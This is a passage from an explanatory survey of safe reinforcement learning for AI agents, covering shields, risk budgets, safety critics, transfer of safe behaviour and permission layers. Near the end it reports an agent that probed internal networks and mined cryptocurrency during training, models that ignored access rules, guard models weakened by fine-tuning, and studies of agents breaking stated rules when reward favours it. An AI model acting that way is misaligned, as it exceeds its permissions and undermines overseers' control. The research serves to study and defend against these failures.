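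In the example, the agent starts with a risk budget of 10%. If it chooses B, the possible breach uses 8 percentage points. The other 2 points cover the 92% of cases in which the agent survives, so its new budget is 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2%. This is too little to choose B again with certainty, but at step two the agent may choose B with a 27% chance and A otherwise, which brings the total risk to 10%.

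*ProSh* (2025) also pairs each state with a risk budget, but for agents that have no model of the environment. It therefore relies on a safety critic, a learned estimate of future risk, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Why there is no largest permission set

Suppose a shield has no budget and records only the state and the step number. A permission set that allows B only at step one is safe, because the risk is 8%. A set that allows B only at step two is safe for the same reason. But if the designer combines the two sets, the agent can use B twice, with a 15.4% chance of a breach.

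If no risk were allowed, there would be a single largest set. Here there are four sets, one for each step, that cannot grow without exceeding the limit, and none contains another. To choose between them, the designer needs to know when B is useful. Suppose B is a shortcut through a narrow gap, and the designer permits it at step one because the drone usually delivers its urgent parcels first. If the next task puts the urgent parcel last, the shield blocks the shortcut, even though using it once would have kept the drone within the limit. A shield built for that task would have avoided this under-grant.

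*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example with two choices and a 30% risk limit. Only one of the four combinations of actions is unsafe, with a risk of 36%. Removing either action in that combination makes the agent safe, but the safety rule doesn't determine which one to remove.

Listing all the forbidden combinations would avoid having to choose, but the list can become very long. In the four-step example, it contains the six pairs of steps. Junges and colleagues construct an environment in which the number of smallest forbidden combinations grows exponentially, reaching 184,756 with 20 choices.

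Their solution is to try one permission set after another. The software computes a safe set, within which the agent learns the costs of its actions and finds the best policy. The software then excludes that policy and computes another set. It stops when a policy meets the cost target or when no safe policy could have a lower cost.

Choosing a set without knowing the objective can greatly worsen performance or have no effect on it. In one of their tests, a robot explorer had to cross a grid without going too far between successful messages to its controller. The best policy in the first set used 113.3 units of energy, about twice as much as necessary. By the third set, the software had found a policy that used 57.3, close to the optimum of 54.5. Both sets were safe. In another test, a robot had to avoid a janitor who moved at random, and the first set already contained the best policy.

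### Choosing what to permit

In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015), the designer assigns a penalty for blocking each action in each state. The software then looks for the permission set with the lowest total penalty among those that guarantee the required property for every policy they permit.

In the four-step example, suppose the penalty for blocking B is 5 at step four and 1 at any other step. If the shield permits B only at step four, it blocks B at the other three steps, for a total penalty of 3. Permitting B only at one of the other steps gives a total of 7. The software therefore permits B only at step four. If all the penalties were equal, the four sets would tie.

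The penalties need not be the reward of any particular task, and Dräger and colleagues say designers should choose them to reflect the actions' relative importance. But a designer can't judge this without some idea of the tasks to come, so the shield still depends on a forecast of the agent's objective.

The designer must also decide how to add up the penalties. Dräger and colleagues offer a simple sum over all states and a version that weights each penalty by how often an agent could expect to meet the blocked action. The choice matters because, when Junges and colleagues tried to permit as many actions as possible, their software often confined the agent to a small part of the environment and then permitted everything in the parts that the agent could no longer reach.

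Even when the penalties are fixed, finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Dräger and colleagues prove this using the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. But their software produces a series of safe permission sets with ever lower penalties, so a designer can stop it early and use the best set found so far.

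### What a risk budget restores

Adding a budget to the state removes the conflict between permission sets. "Step two with 10% left" and "step two with 2.2% left" are now different states, so the shield can permit B in the first and refuse it in the second.

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume a known model and prove that every policy their shield permits is safe. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the best permitted policy gets nearly as much reward as the best safe one, and exactly as much if the shield's risk bound is exact. They don't use the reward to build the shield, so one shield serves all rewards for a given risk limit. They observe that when the limit is zero, their shield is almost the same as that of Alshiekh and colleagues.

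This independence covers a single run with a single budget. If an assistant works through several tasks on one budget, an early task may use it up, and the shield will then block actions that a later task needs. Giving each task a fresh budget avoids this but lets the total risk grow. For example, 100 tasks with a 0.1% risk each have a 9.5% chance of at least one breach. Someone has to decide how to divide the risk among tasks based on how much each task matters.

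### Rewards that favour the model's errors

A risk budget covers only the risks in the model. Suppose a shield permits 100 actions at each step, including one dangerous action that it permits because of an error in the model. An agent that is indifferent between the actions chooses the dangerous one about once every 100 steps. If a new task gives the highest reward for that action, a well-trained agent will choose it almost every time. Breaches become about 100 times as common even though the shield and its 1% error rate haven't changed, and tests with the indifferent agent would have suggested that the shield was nearly perfect.

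These numbers are hypothetical, but there are good reasons to expect high rewards and harmful model errors to occur in the same places. A drone saves time by flying close to buildings, where a small error in the model's wind speeds matters most. An unshielded agent might learn from its crashes that the route is dangerous, but an agent that trains in a simulator with the same error as the shield will learn only that the route saves time.

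Estimating risks from data creates a second problem, which is that an unsafe shortcut can pass by chance. If a shortcut fails 15% of the time and the designer tests it 20 times, it has a 40% chance of failing at most twice and so appearing to meet a 10% limit. If the environment contains ten such shortcuts, each tested separately, at least one will almost certainly pass, and an agent with a strong reward for saving time has reason to use it.

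### Cautious estimates

A shield can allow for errors in its model by using the highest risk consistent with the data instead of the best single estimate. For each probability in the model, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an interval that contains the true value with a chosen confidence. The shield then uses the worst probabilities within these intervals. If the shortcut failed twice in 20 tests, the 95% interval for its failure probability runs from about 1% to 32%, so a shield with a 10% limit blocks it.

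This caution also blocks safe actions. After 20 tests without a failure, an action's interval still reaches 17%. The upper end falls below 10% after 36 tests without a failure, and below 0.1% after about 3,700.

The researchers compared these cautious shields with shields that used single best estimates. They tested both kinds in two versions of each of three small environments, including the game *Pacman*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small or moderate numbers of samples, the shields that used single estimates often failed to meet the required level of safety, although the agents often earned high rewards. This fits the idea that agents benefit from underestimated risks, but the experiment didn't separate that effect from ordinary errors in the estimates.

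The cautious shields met the required safety level wherever the researchers could build them. In a slippery version of *Pacman*, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to build one. Agents using the cautious shields earned less when data were scarce, but as the samples grew, they earned nearly as much as with a fully known model. The researchers measured safety over only 15 episodes at a time, which is too few to detect rare breaches.

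More data can't solve every problem with the model, because an outcome that never occurred in the samples may still be possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know which outcomes are possible, or that every possible outcome has at least some known minimum probability. Neither assumption is easy to justify for an office assistant.

### Learning more during the run

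A shield can also start out cautious and permit more as it learns. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. A train at speed v with braking rate b needs v²/(2b) to stop. The shield lets the train accelerate only if it could still brake in time afterwards.

The train's exact braking strength is unknown, so the shield starts with a pessimistic bound and tightens it using noisy measurements. For example, a train travelling at 30 metres per second with a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 metres per second squared needs up to 900 metres to stop. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.9, it needs at most 500 metres, and the shield can let it accelerate for longer.

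Each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a total safety budget, such as one in a million. Each time the shield tightens a bound, it deducts the new bound's chance of error from the budget. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its current bounds and stops learning. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of ever breaching the safety rule stays within the budget, whatever the agent does.

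The proof requires strict rules about measurements. If an agent could measure the brakes ten times and keep only the most favourable reading, the shield would soon overestimate the brakes. So the part of the agent that decides how to combine measurements can see which ones are available, but not their values. The shield also never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle, because the earlier result may have influenced where the train went next. An agent can still learn to allocate the safety budget to whichever bounds help its task most, so the task affects how quickly the shield relaxes its restrictions, but not whether the guarantee holds.

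The guarantee depends on the form of the model, which in this example assumes that the relation between the braking command and the train's response never changes. If rain makes the rails slippery after the shield has tightened its bounds, the proof no longer applies. Feng and colleagues handle one kind of change in a second example, where the slope of the track varies by an unknown amount. They assume a maximum rate of variation, so a measurement becomes less informative as the train moves away from where it was taken.

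*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model, the shield and the agent's policy together during training. It assumes that the environment doesn't change and that the designer already knows every state and every possible transition, so only the probabilities have to be learned.

### Learning from behaviour and from accidents

When a shield learns from an agent at work, the agent's task affects which data the shield learns from. A delivery drone, for example, collects most of its data along its delivery routes. If its next task is to inspect roofs, the shield has little information about the places the drone will visit, and the designer has to decide whether to block or permit actions that no agent has tried. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling every action in every state of a simulator.

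*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that starts with no model and builds one from the agent's experience, grouping histories that seem to lead to similar results. If an action caused trouble after one history, the shield can block it after a similar one, even if the agent has never tried it there. Early in training, however, a standard version of the method wrongly classed many safe actions as unsafe, which kept the agent from exploring. The researchers therefore required more evidence before grouping histories and let the agent try actions that the model had not seen.

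This substantially reduced undesired events during training but did not eliminate them. It also makes the shield weakest when the task changes, because a new reward is likely to favour actions the agent had no reason to try before.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) uses a simpler method. Whenever an agent makes a catastrophic mistake, the shield records the state and the action in a table and never permits that action in that state again. Several agents can share the table. Because an entry records the danger and not the reward, it remains valid for every task in the same environment. In a small simulated world, agents with this shield made fewer catastrophic mistakes and collected more reward than agents that used several other methods. The advantage was especially large when several agents shared their experience or worked on several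 tasks.

Every mistake has to happen once before the shield can prevent it. If an environment contains ten dangerous actions and each new task favours a different one, the table allows ten catastrophes. Each entry in the table also covers only one exact situation. If an office assistant has mailed the payroll file to all staff, the table stops it from doing so again, but not from mailing the file to a client. Shperberg and colleagues suggest adding a learned classifier that could recognise similar mistakes, but it might also block safe actions.

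The method also requires someone to identify the mistake correctly. As with the car heading for the cliff, the agent may have made its mistake many steps before the accident, and blocking only the last step would not help. In their experiments, Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent learns at once which action was to blame. They suggest that outside a simulation, experts could investigate each accident, as they already do for aircraft and self-driving cars.

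## Learned safety judgements on tasks not seen in training

Unlike a table of past catastrophes, a neural network trained on failures can be used to assess situations that only resemble earlier ones, so a developer might hope to train it on one task and rely on it for the next. Some researchers use such a network to filter the agent's actions, much as a shield does, while others train the agent itself to behave safely. In both cases, the safe behaviour is learned from particular tasks and may not carry over to others.

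### Predicting failure

A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates how likely an agent is to fail later if it takes a given action now. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained one while a simulated robot practised in a setting where failures did no harm, then used it to filter the robot's actions as the robot learned a harder task. The critic needs only a signal I(s), which is 1 if the agent has failed in state s (for instance, by falling over) and 0 otherwise, so nobody had to write down which actions were dangerous.

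The critic's estimate Q(s, a) should satisfy this equation:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × the average of Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent's policy π chooses there. The estimate is 1 if the agent has already failed. Otherwise, it is γ times the average estimate one step later, taken over the possible next states and the policy's possible choices. The factor γ is a number below 1 that makes distant failures count for less. Training adjusts the network until the two sides of the equation agree as closely as possible on the recorded experience.

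The filter samples some actions from the policy and removes those with an estimate above a limit ε. If none are left, the agent takes the sampled action with the lowest estimate. Srinivasan and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and γ to 0.7 by default. With these values, the filter blocks an action if failure is certain in six steps (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12) but allows it if failure is certain in seven (0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08). A car heading for a cliff would be safe only if it could still stop when it was six steps from the edge.

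### The old policy inside the estimate

A probabilistic shield assumes that the agent will act as safely as it can from then on, but the critic assumes that the agent will keep following π, which was trained on the old task's reward.

This can make the critic too strict. Suppose a drone can enter an alley where slow flight is harmless and fast flight ends in a crash 20% of the time. If the old policy always flew fast, then ignoring γ, the critic puts the crash risk of entering the alley at about 20%. A filter with a 10% limit then keeps the drone out, even if the new task is an inspection that requires slow flight.

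Learning from the old policy can also make the critic too lax. If that policy always flew slowly, the critic rates the alley as harmless, but its training data include no fast flight there, so its estimate for fast flight is a guess. Even accurate estimates can mislead. If the old policy took no risks, the critic rates each risky action as though the agent would take only that one. A new reward may lead the agent to take such actions repeatedly, and the small risks add up.

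Srinivasan and colleagues recognised the first problem, that a critic trained on a random early policy rates even careful actions as dangerous because reckless ones follow them. They therefore defined the critic relative to policies that it filters itself. But the untrained critic overestimated danger so much that it rejected most safe actions, so they computed its training targets from the unfiltered policy's choices. They also trained it mostly on recent runs, which tied its estimates more closely to the latest policy.

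They proved that filtered policies stay within the risk limit on a new task, given four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exact.
- Every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state.
- Any step that can cause a failure does so with a probability above ε. This excludes small risks that add up.
- The critic's earlier experience covers every state and action that the agent meets while learning the new task.

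The last assumption is the least likely to hold when the new task is very different from the old one. Srinivasan and colleagues made these assumptions only for the proof and did not rely on them in their experiments.

### Moving a critic to another task

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to walk at 0.4. While learning the faster gait, it fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without the critic. In another experiment, an agent had to cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round, and it fell into the lava only 1% of the time. It took the longer way when its risk limit was 5% and the bridge when the limit was 20%.

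The third test used a simulated hand that had learned to rotate a cube by a quarter turn and then had to turn it an eighth further. With the critic, it dropped the cube less often than with any competing method, but an agent without a critic did the task better, though with more drops. All these task changes were modest, since the robots kept the same bodies and could fail in the same ways, and the new goals were close to the old ones.

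Other researchers found that a learned safety policy can fail when a new goal leads the agent into unfamiliar states. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a cart that balances a pole. One policy drives the cart towards a goal, and a separately trained safety policy takes over when the estimated risk gets too high. In one failed run, the safety policy took over before the mistake but didn't prevent it. The goal-seeking policy had steered the cart towards states that the safety policy had seldom visited in its own training.

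Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, explain how the critic can go wrong in this way. Their robot arm has to lift an open bag without spilling the contents. If the critic learns only from a cautious policy, its training data may not include grasping the bag, so it gives poor estimates for the actions the task requires. They added actions from the task policy to the critic's training data. They also replaced the sharp boundary between "safe" and "failed" with a gradual one, which let the filter adjust the robot's actions instead of handing control to a safety policy. The robot completed the task safely in 80% of attempts, compared with 38% under an earlier kind of filter, but the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Training the critic on the task policy's actions also makes it dependent on the task.

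Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a network to predict how many steps separate a state from a failure. They gave its prediction to the agent as extra information and did not use it to block actions. The predictions worked better when the network was trained on behaviour from many past policies rather than only the current one.

Mani and colleagues then moved the network from a task in which a simulated robot presses buttons in a set order to one in which it travels to a goal. Even with its weights frozen, the network helped the new agent learn faster and respect the safety limit sooner. But a network trained from scratch on the new task led to better final performance, because the harmful states were in different places. Part of the harm was also specific to the old task, which counted pressing the wrong button as a breach. *Safer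 Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021), which also transfers a separate hazard module between tasks, avoids this difficulty by assuming that the hazards never change.

### Taking the policy out of the formula

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use a critic whose definition mentions no task policy. Let h(s) measure the harm in state s, with positive values for a breach. Their ideal critic satisfies:

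Q*(s, a) = the larger of h(s) and the smallest Q*(s′, a′) over all actions a′

The critic uses the smallest value instead of the average over the policy's choices, so it checks whether any safe continuation exists, as a shield does. If Q*(s, a) is zero or less, the agent can take action a and still avoid every breach. A second network changes the agent's proposed actions as little as possible to satisfy this condition. The agent trains with this filter in place, so it can adapt to the corrections.

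In simulation, a humanoid robot had to walk while keeping every part of its body out of a protected area. It reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. When a strong push made a fall unavoidable, the robot learned to fall away from the area.

Zhang and colleagues note that the trained network only approximates the ideal critic and certifies nothing. It also depends on what the robot has tried, so the task still affects the network through its training data, even though the formula no longer includes the task. As the task policy changes, the researchers keep old records of breaches and near misses in the training data so that the network doesn't forget them. They also sometimes give control of the robot to a backup policy that tries to minimise harm, so that the critic is also trained on actions the task policy would not take.

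### Imitating a safe teacher

Many developers train the agent itself on examples of safe behaviour instead of using a separate critic. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) asked in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* whether agents trained this way behave badly on new tasks because the training methods are poor or because safe behaviour is inherently harder to extend to new tasks.

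The experiment compared two students. One imitated a safe teacher, and the other imitated a teacher that did the same tasks but ignored safety. Each student trained on some tasks and then faced new ones. The experiment measured how far each student's actions were from what its own teacher would have done in the same situation. It did not compare rewards, because safety requirements can change how much reward is attainable.

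They studied two kinds of safety. *Risk avoidance* means staying out of a set of forbidden states. *Risk handling* means coping with problems such as a gust of wind or a customer's invalid email address.

The explanation uses the *Lipschitz constant* of a function, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Here the input is the task and the output is the right way to do it. If the constant is small, similar tasks have similar solutions, and a student can guess the solution to a new task from the tasks it has seen. If the constant is large, two nearly identical tasks may need very different solutions, so the student needs many more examples.

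### The theorem

Slutzky and colleagues proved their main result for *linear-quadratic control*. The next state is Ax + Bu + Dw, where x is the current state, u is the agent's action, w is a disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The cost function penalises the state's deviations from zero, weighted by a matrix Q, and the agent's effort, weighted by a matrix R. The task is Q, which determines which deviations matter most. (This Q is unrelated to the critic's Q.) The unsafe teacher minimises the expected cost under random disturbances. The safe teacher minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a given total size. Each chooses actions by multiplying the state by a matrix K(Q).

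A heated room gives a version with single numbers. Let x be the difference between the room's temperature and the desired one. Left alone, the room keeps a fraction a of this difference from one step to the next. The heater's effect is b, the cost of running it is r, and q is how much the occupants mind being too warm or too cold. For small q, the strengths of the two teachers' corrections are:

unsafe: approximately a × b × q ÷ (r × (1 − a²))

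safe: b × q ÷ (r × (1 − a))

With a = 0.05, b = 0.5 and r = 1, raising q from 0 to 0.1 increases the unsafe correction by 0.0025 and the safe one by 0.053, 21 times as much. The unsafe teacher's correction assumes brief random draughts, whose effects disappear almost by themselves in this room, so it hardly changes however much the occupants mind. The safe teacher's correction assumes a window that stays open and keeps letting in cold air, so it depends heavily on q.

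The general theorem compares the Lipschitz constants of the two mappings from Q to K:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_unsafe), where c = α³ ÷ (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

‖A‖ is the largest fraction of any deviation that can remain after one step, ‖B‖ is the largest effect of an action of unit size, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when the penalty on effort is small. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 if the same part of the system recovers most slowly, responds most strongly and has the smallest penalty on effort.

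The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the system must settle quickly enough on its own. Second, the fixed matrices must be symmetric and commute with one another, which in effect splits the system into separate one-number problems like the heated room. Third, the part of the system that determines α must carry over some of its state from step to step and be exposed to disturbances.

The factor c grows without limit as ‖A‖ approaches zero, but it can also fall below one. In one set of numerical tests, Slutzky and colleagues fixed ‖B‖ at 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ at 1 and α at 0.9, which makes c equal to 0.243 ÷ ‖A‖. At ‖A‖ = 0.05, c is 4.9. At ‖A‖ = 0.35, which still satisfies the first assumption, c is 0.69, so the theorem doesn't establish that the safe mapping is the steeper one.

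The weakness seems to be in the proof more than in the conclusion. In the heated room, the safe correction changes (1 + a) ÷ a times as fast as the unsafe one for small q, which is always more than twice as fast. Slutzky and colleagues also estimated the constants for random systems, including 90 generated without enforcing the assumptions, and found the safe mapping consistently steeper. A more serious gap is that the theorem doesn't address how many mistakes a student makes. Slutzky and colleagues rely on earlier work in learning theory to link steepness to difficulty. The theorem also covers only risk handling, not forbidden states.

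### Three experiments

For linear control and the drone, the error is the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's, divided by the squared size of the teacher's output and multiplied by 10,000. For the language model, it is the percentage of actions that didn't match the teacher's exactly.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
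| Linear control, unlimited data | Safe | 1.2 | 1265.5 |
| Linear control, unlimited data | Unsafe | 13.2 | 14.2 |
| Linear control, limited data | Safe | 2.2 | 4018.1 |
| Linear control, limited data | Unsafe | 1.4 | 33.8 |
| Drone | Safe, avoids forbidden regions | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Drone | Safe, handles gusts | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| Drone | Unsafe | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
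| Language-model agent | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the first experiment, "unlimited data" means that the student was given the teacher's exact matrix K for each training task rather than samples of its actions. The number of tasks was still finite, with 64,000 for training and 16,000 for testing. On new tasks, the error was typically about 36% of the size of the correct answer for the safe teacher's student and about 4% for the unsafe teacher's student. The unsafe teacher's student did almost as well on new tasks as on training tasks. The safe teacher's student had the lower error on training tasks, but its error was about a thousand times larger on new ones.

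The second experiment used a simulated four-rotor drone, which had two seconds to fly towards a target. The student learned from 150 flights to 30 targets and then had to fly to ten others. For risk avoidance, the space contained 25 forbidden cubes. For risk handling, an adversary pushed the drone with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. On new targets, the commands from the safe teachers' students were off by about 12% and 14% of the size of the correct command, compared with about 5% for the unsafe teacher's student.

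These errors measure each student's distance from its teacher, so they show that students learned safe flying poorly but not how often their flights were unsafe. A student can deviate from its teacher and still miss every cube, while a small deviation near a cube can take it inside.

In the third experiment, the agent used a web browser to create and update customer records. One teacher was GPT-5.2 with seven safety rules in its prompt, and the other was GPT-5.2 without them. The rules require the agent, for example, to warn the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number that doesn't have ten digits. The student was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with about a billion parameters. It was trained on 24 kinds of task and tested on six new ones, and it was never given the text of the rules.

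The two students did almost equally well on new examples of familiar tasks. On new kinds of task, the error of the safe teacher's student rose by more than nine percentage points, while that of the unsafe teacher's student rose by about one. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which required actions to match exactly. A correct warning in different words counted as a mistake, and the safe teacher had more warnings to write. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions to do the jobs that the unsafe teacher did in 2,349, so about one in eight of its actions was extra. If most of these extra actions were warnings, differences in wording could explain much of the gap.

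None of the three experiments gave the student the rule itself or let it learn from the consequences of its own actions. A much larger model with the seven rules in its prompt might apply them well to new kinds of task, as the GPT-5.2 teacher did. The results are strong evidence that safety judgements learned by imitation on a limited set of tasks transfer poorly, and much weaker evidence about other ways of teaching them.

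### The same cubes for every target

The 25 forbidden cubes never moved and were all the same size, so the same 75 coordinates and one length describe them for every target. Yet the student's error on new targets was almost six times as large when it learned from the teacher that avoided the cubes as when it learned from the one that ignored them.

Even when the forbidden set is fixed, the right way to avoid it can change a lot from task to task. Suppose a drone has to reach a point 100 metres away, behind a building. If the point moves one metre to the side, the straight route turns by about half a degree. But the shortest safe route may switch from the left of the building to the right, which might turn the drone's initial heading by 40 degrees. Testing whether a position is inside the building requires only the position, but a policy that avoids the building has to account for both the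 building and the target.

Slutzky and colleagues also gave the drone's student only the drone's state and the target as inputs, so it could learn about the cubes only from the detours in its teacher's flights. The safe teacher had practised on all 40 targets, including the ten that were new to the student, so safe ways to reach them existed.

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) sets out conditions under which a policy that is safe on one task remains safe on another. The parts of the environment that affect safety must work the same way in both tasks, and the new task must allow at least as much harm as the old one. But the old policy may not be able to do the new task, because the new task's goal may not exist in the old setting. The agent then has to learn new behaviour, which may not be safe.

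Some researchers therefore try to learn the forbidden set from demonstrations instead of learning the policy. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) describes a method for finding one forbidden set that explains an expert's behaviour across several tasks. For instance, a car has to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. If the expert passed up a more efficient route, the method treats part of that route as probably forbidden. It can reveal only the parts of the set that the expert had a reason to go around in some demonstration.

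The learned set can also be far too large. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) notes that such methods typically forbid everything the expert didn't do. A kitchen robot that watches someone make a sandwich might conclude that clearing the table is forbidden, when the real rule is not to break plates. Kim and colleagues use demonstrations of several tasks to narrow the set. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested whether a learned set still works for an agent with a different body or reward. Robots performed at an expert level under the constraints its method learned. Two simpler methods forbade so much that robots earned less reward than one trained with no constraints.

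### Moving the rule outside the model

Slutzky and colleagues did not test a permission layer. They suggest looking for ways to represent tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relation between them. Their results also give some reason to keep a fixed rule outside the model, though this is an inference. If a rule is the same for every task and the difficulty lies in combining it with each new goal, a layer that checks only the rule avoids that difficulty.

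The customer-record experiment fits this argument best. The researchers wrote short programs that inspect an agent's list of actions to judge whether it followed the seven rules. A permission layer could run similar checks while the agent works and refuse to save a record until the agent has warned the user. These checks would work on the six new kinds of task without training. But they wouldn't write the warning, so an agent that had never learned to give one couldn't save the record.

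For the drone, the argument is weaker. A layer would need the positions of the cubes and how soon the drone must turn to miss them. Twelve numbers describe the drone's state, which gives far too many combinations for a program to list. The designer would probably need a simpler model or a learned critic, and the critic could again be wrong in places that earlier tasks never reached. The tests with gusts don't support an outside rule at all, because no action is forbidden in them. The safe teacher flies in a way that copes better with being pushed.

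An outside rule can also be bad. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to recommend insulin and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Each agent trained on one patient and then did the same task for nine others, whose bodies responded differently. With seven of the eight training methods, the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. With the eighth, it was below 40% from the start.

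Kwon and colleagues then added two kinds of outside layer without retraining the agents or giving them a new objective. One applied the same fixed thresholds for glucose and active insulin to every patient, and it often made matters worse. It responded to high glucose with large doses of insulin, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which pushed glucose up again. The other layer predicted each patient's glucose up to two hours ahead, adjusted its predictions to that patient's recent readings, and steered the agent away from recommendations that looked dangerous. For patients with type 2 diabetes and insulin pumps, it raised the time in the healthy range by about 14 percentage points with two of the stronger training methods.

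## Further training on a new objective

Fine-tuning an agent changes its weights through further training. A permission layer outside the model still gives the same verdict on any given action, but the agent may propose different actions.

An office assistant retrained to get quick replies from customers may start attaching internal files that it was always allowed to send. Training can also make an agent better at finding gaps in its permissions. If a permission layer blocks all deletions but lets the assistant edit files, and training rewards freeing space, the assistant may learn to blank files instead.

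*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, an agent model called ROME began probing internal networks and using the training servers to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt had asked for either. The developers found out from firewall alerts, not from their training measurements.

A permission that exists only as an instruction is more exposed, because the weights that training changes also determine whether the agent obeys it.

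### Stated and enforced permissions

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, compared both forms of the same rule. Their agent controlled a simulated front-door lock and received requests from other agents to open it. The rule had seven conditions, including that a sensor or phone had confirmed a resident's presence within the last 30 seconds. They tested four open models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning.

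| How the rule was applied | Unauthorised requests accepted |
|---|---|
| No rule | 87% |
| One-line instruction | 91% |
| Full rule in the instructions, with a tool for checking the home's state | 25% |
| Separate language model checks each request | 18% |
| Fixed program checks each request | 0% |

With the full rule in the instructions, the failure rate ranged from 7% to 88% depending on the model and its settings. In 177 of 183 wrongful unlockings, the model had looked up the home's state and received the value that should have stopped it. Models often accepted values that were nearly right, such as a name with the wrong capitalisation. The fixed program rejected such values and accepted every authorised request.

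Zhan and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, and they warn that fine-tuned models may behave differently. Still, the range from 7% to 88% suggests that whether a model follows a written rule can depend strongly on its weights.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applied the same enforced rules to five models ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. In simulated customer service, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed records without enforcement, and none with it. But the formal rules covered only part of the written company policy. A language model judge found breaches of that policy in 9.7% of conversations without enforcement and 5.6% with it. These figures are approximate because the judge can make mistakes.

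In a second set of tests, attackers tried to misuse the agents directly. With the same kind of layer in place, 3.3% of attacks succeeded against the smallest model, 11.0% against the 9-billion-parameter model, and 3.7% against the largest. The harm that gets past a fixed layer therefore depends partly on the model behind it.

Many developers rely on instructions even where a check would be easy. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of agent software, found that programs never verify 67% of the constraints that apply to their prompts. Ordinary code could have checked 268 of the constraints that appeared only in a prompt, such as limits on list length.

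The enforced form has two weaknesses. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that sandboxes and tool authorisation can survive a change of weights unless the person fine-tuning the model also controls them. The second weakness is that some enforcement layers are themselves language models, whose verdicts can change when developers fine-tune them for a new field. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found that even harmless training data can leave such a guard unable to tell an attack from a routine request.

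### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested what happens to stated permissions when the reward favours breaking them. In one type of task, the agent has to complete computing jobs locally or by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the software lets the agent exceed the limit. An agent that has made u requests and makes q more breaks the rule if u + q is greater than its allowance A. Spreading the requests over several accounts makes no difference if the allowance applies to all the accounts combined.

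Shen built more than 800 tasks of eight types. Others involve dividing a budget over several periods, or repairing software and publishing a test report that matches the current version. A task with a conflict between reward and rules has to meet two conditions:

- The agent can complete the task without breaking a rule.
- At least one way of breaking a rule earns more than every compliant strategy.

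To check the first condition, Shen's software runs a compliant solution with the tools the agent will have. To check the second, it calculates the highest reward any compliant strategy could earn, or an upper bound on it, and then runs a violation that earns more. The conflict is therefore certain before training starts and does not depend on anyone's judgement of what the agent did.

Let V_c be the best compliant reward and V_s the best reward from a violation. If every run that breaks a rule loses λ points, compliance becomes the best strategy when:

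λ > V_s − V_c

In one task about billing software, the best compliant strategy earned 0.87, while a violation that combined unauthorised requests with an outdated report earned 0.91. A penalty of 0.03 would still leave the violation ahead, at 0.88. A penalty of 0.05 would reduce it to 0.86, making the compliant strategy the best option if no other violation earns more than 0.91. Shen used a penalty of 1.

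The inequality determines which strategy is best, but training may not find that strategy. The penalty is also the same for one breach as for ten, so an agent that has already broken a rule loses nothing more by breaking others in the same run.

### What the task reward taught

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, using a method that compares several attempts at each task and reinforces the better ones. The model's instructions included the rules throughout training and testing. Shen called a violation profitable if it earned more than any compliant strategy could.

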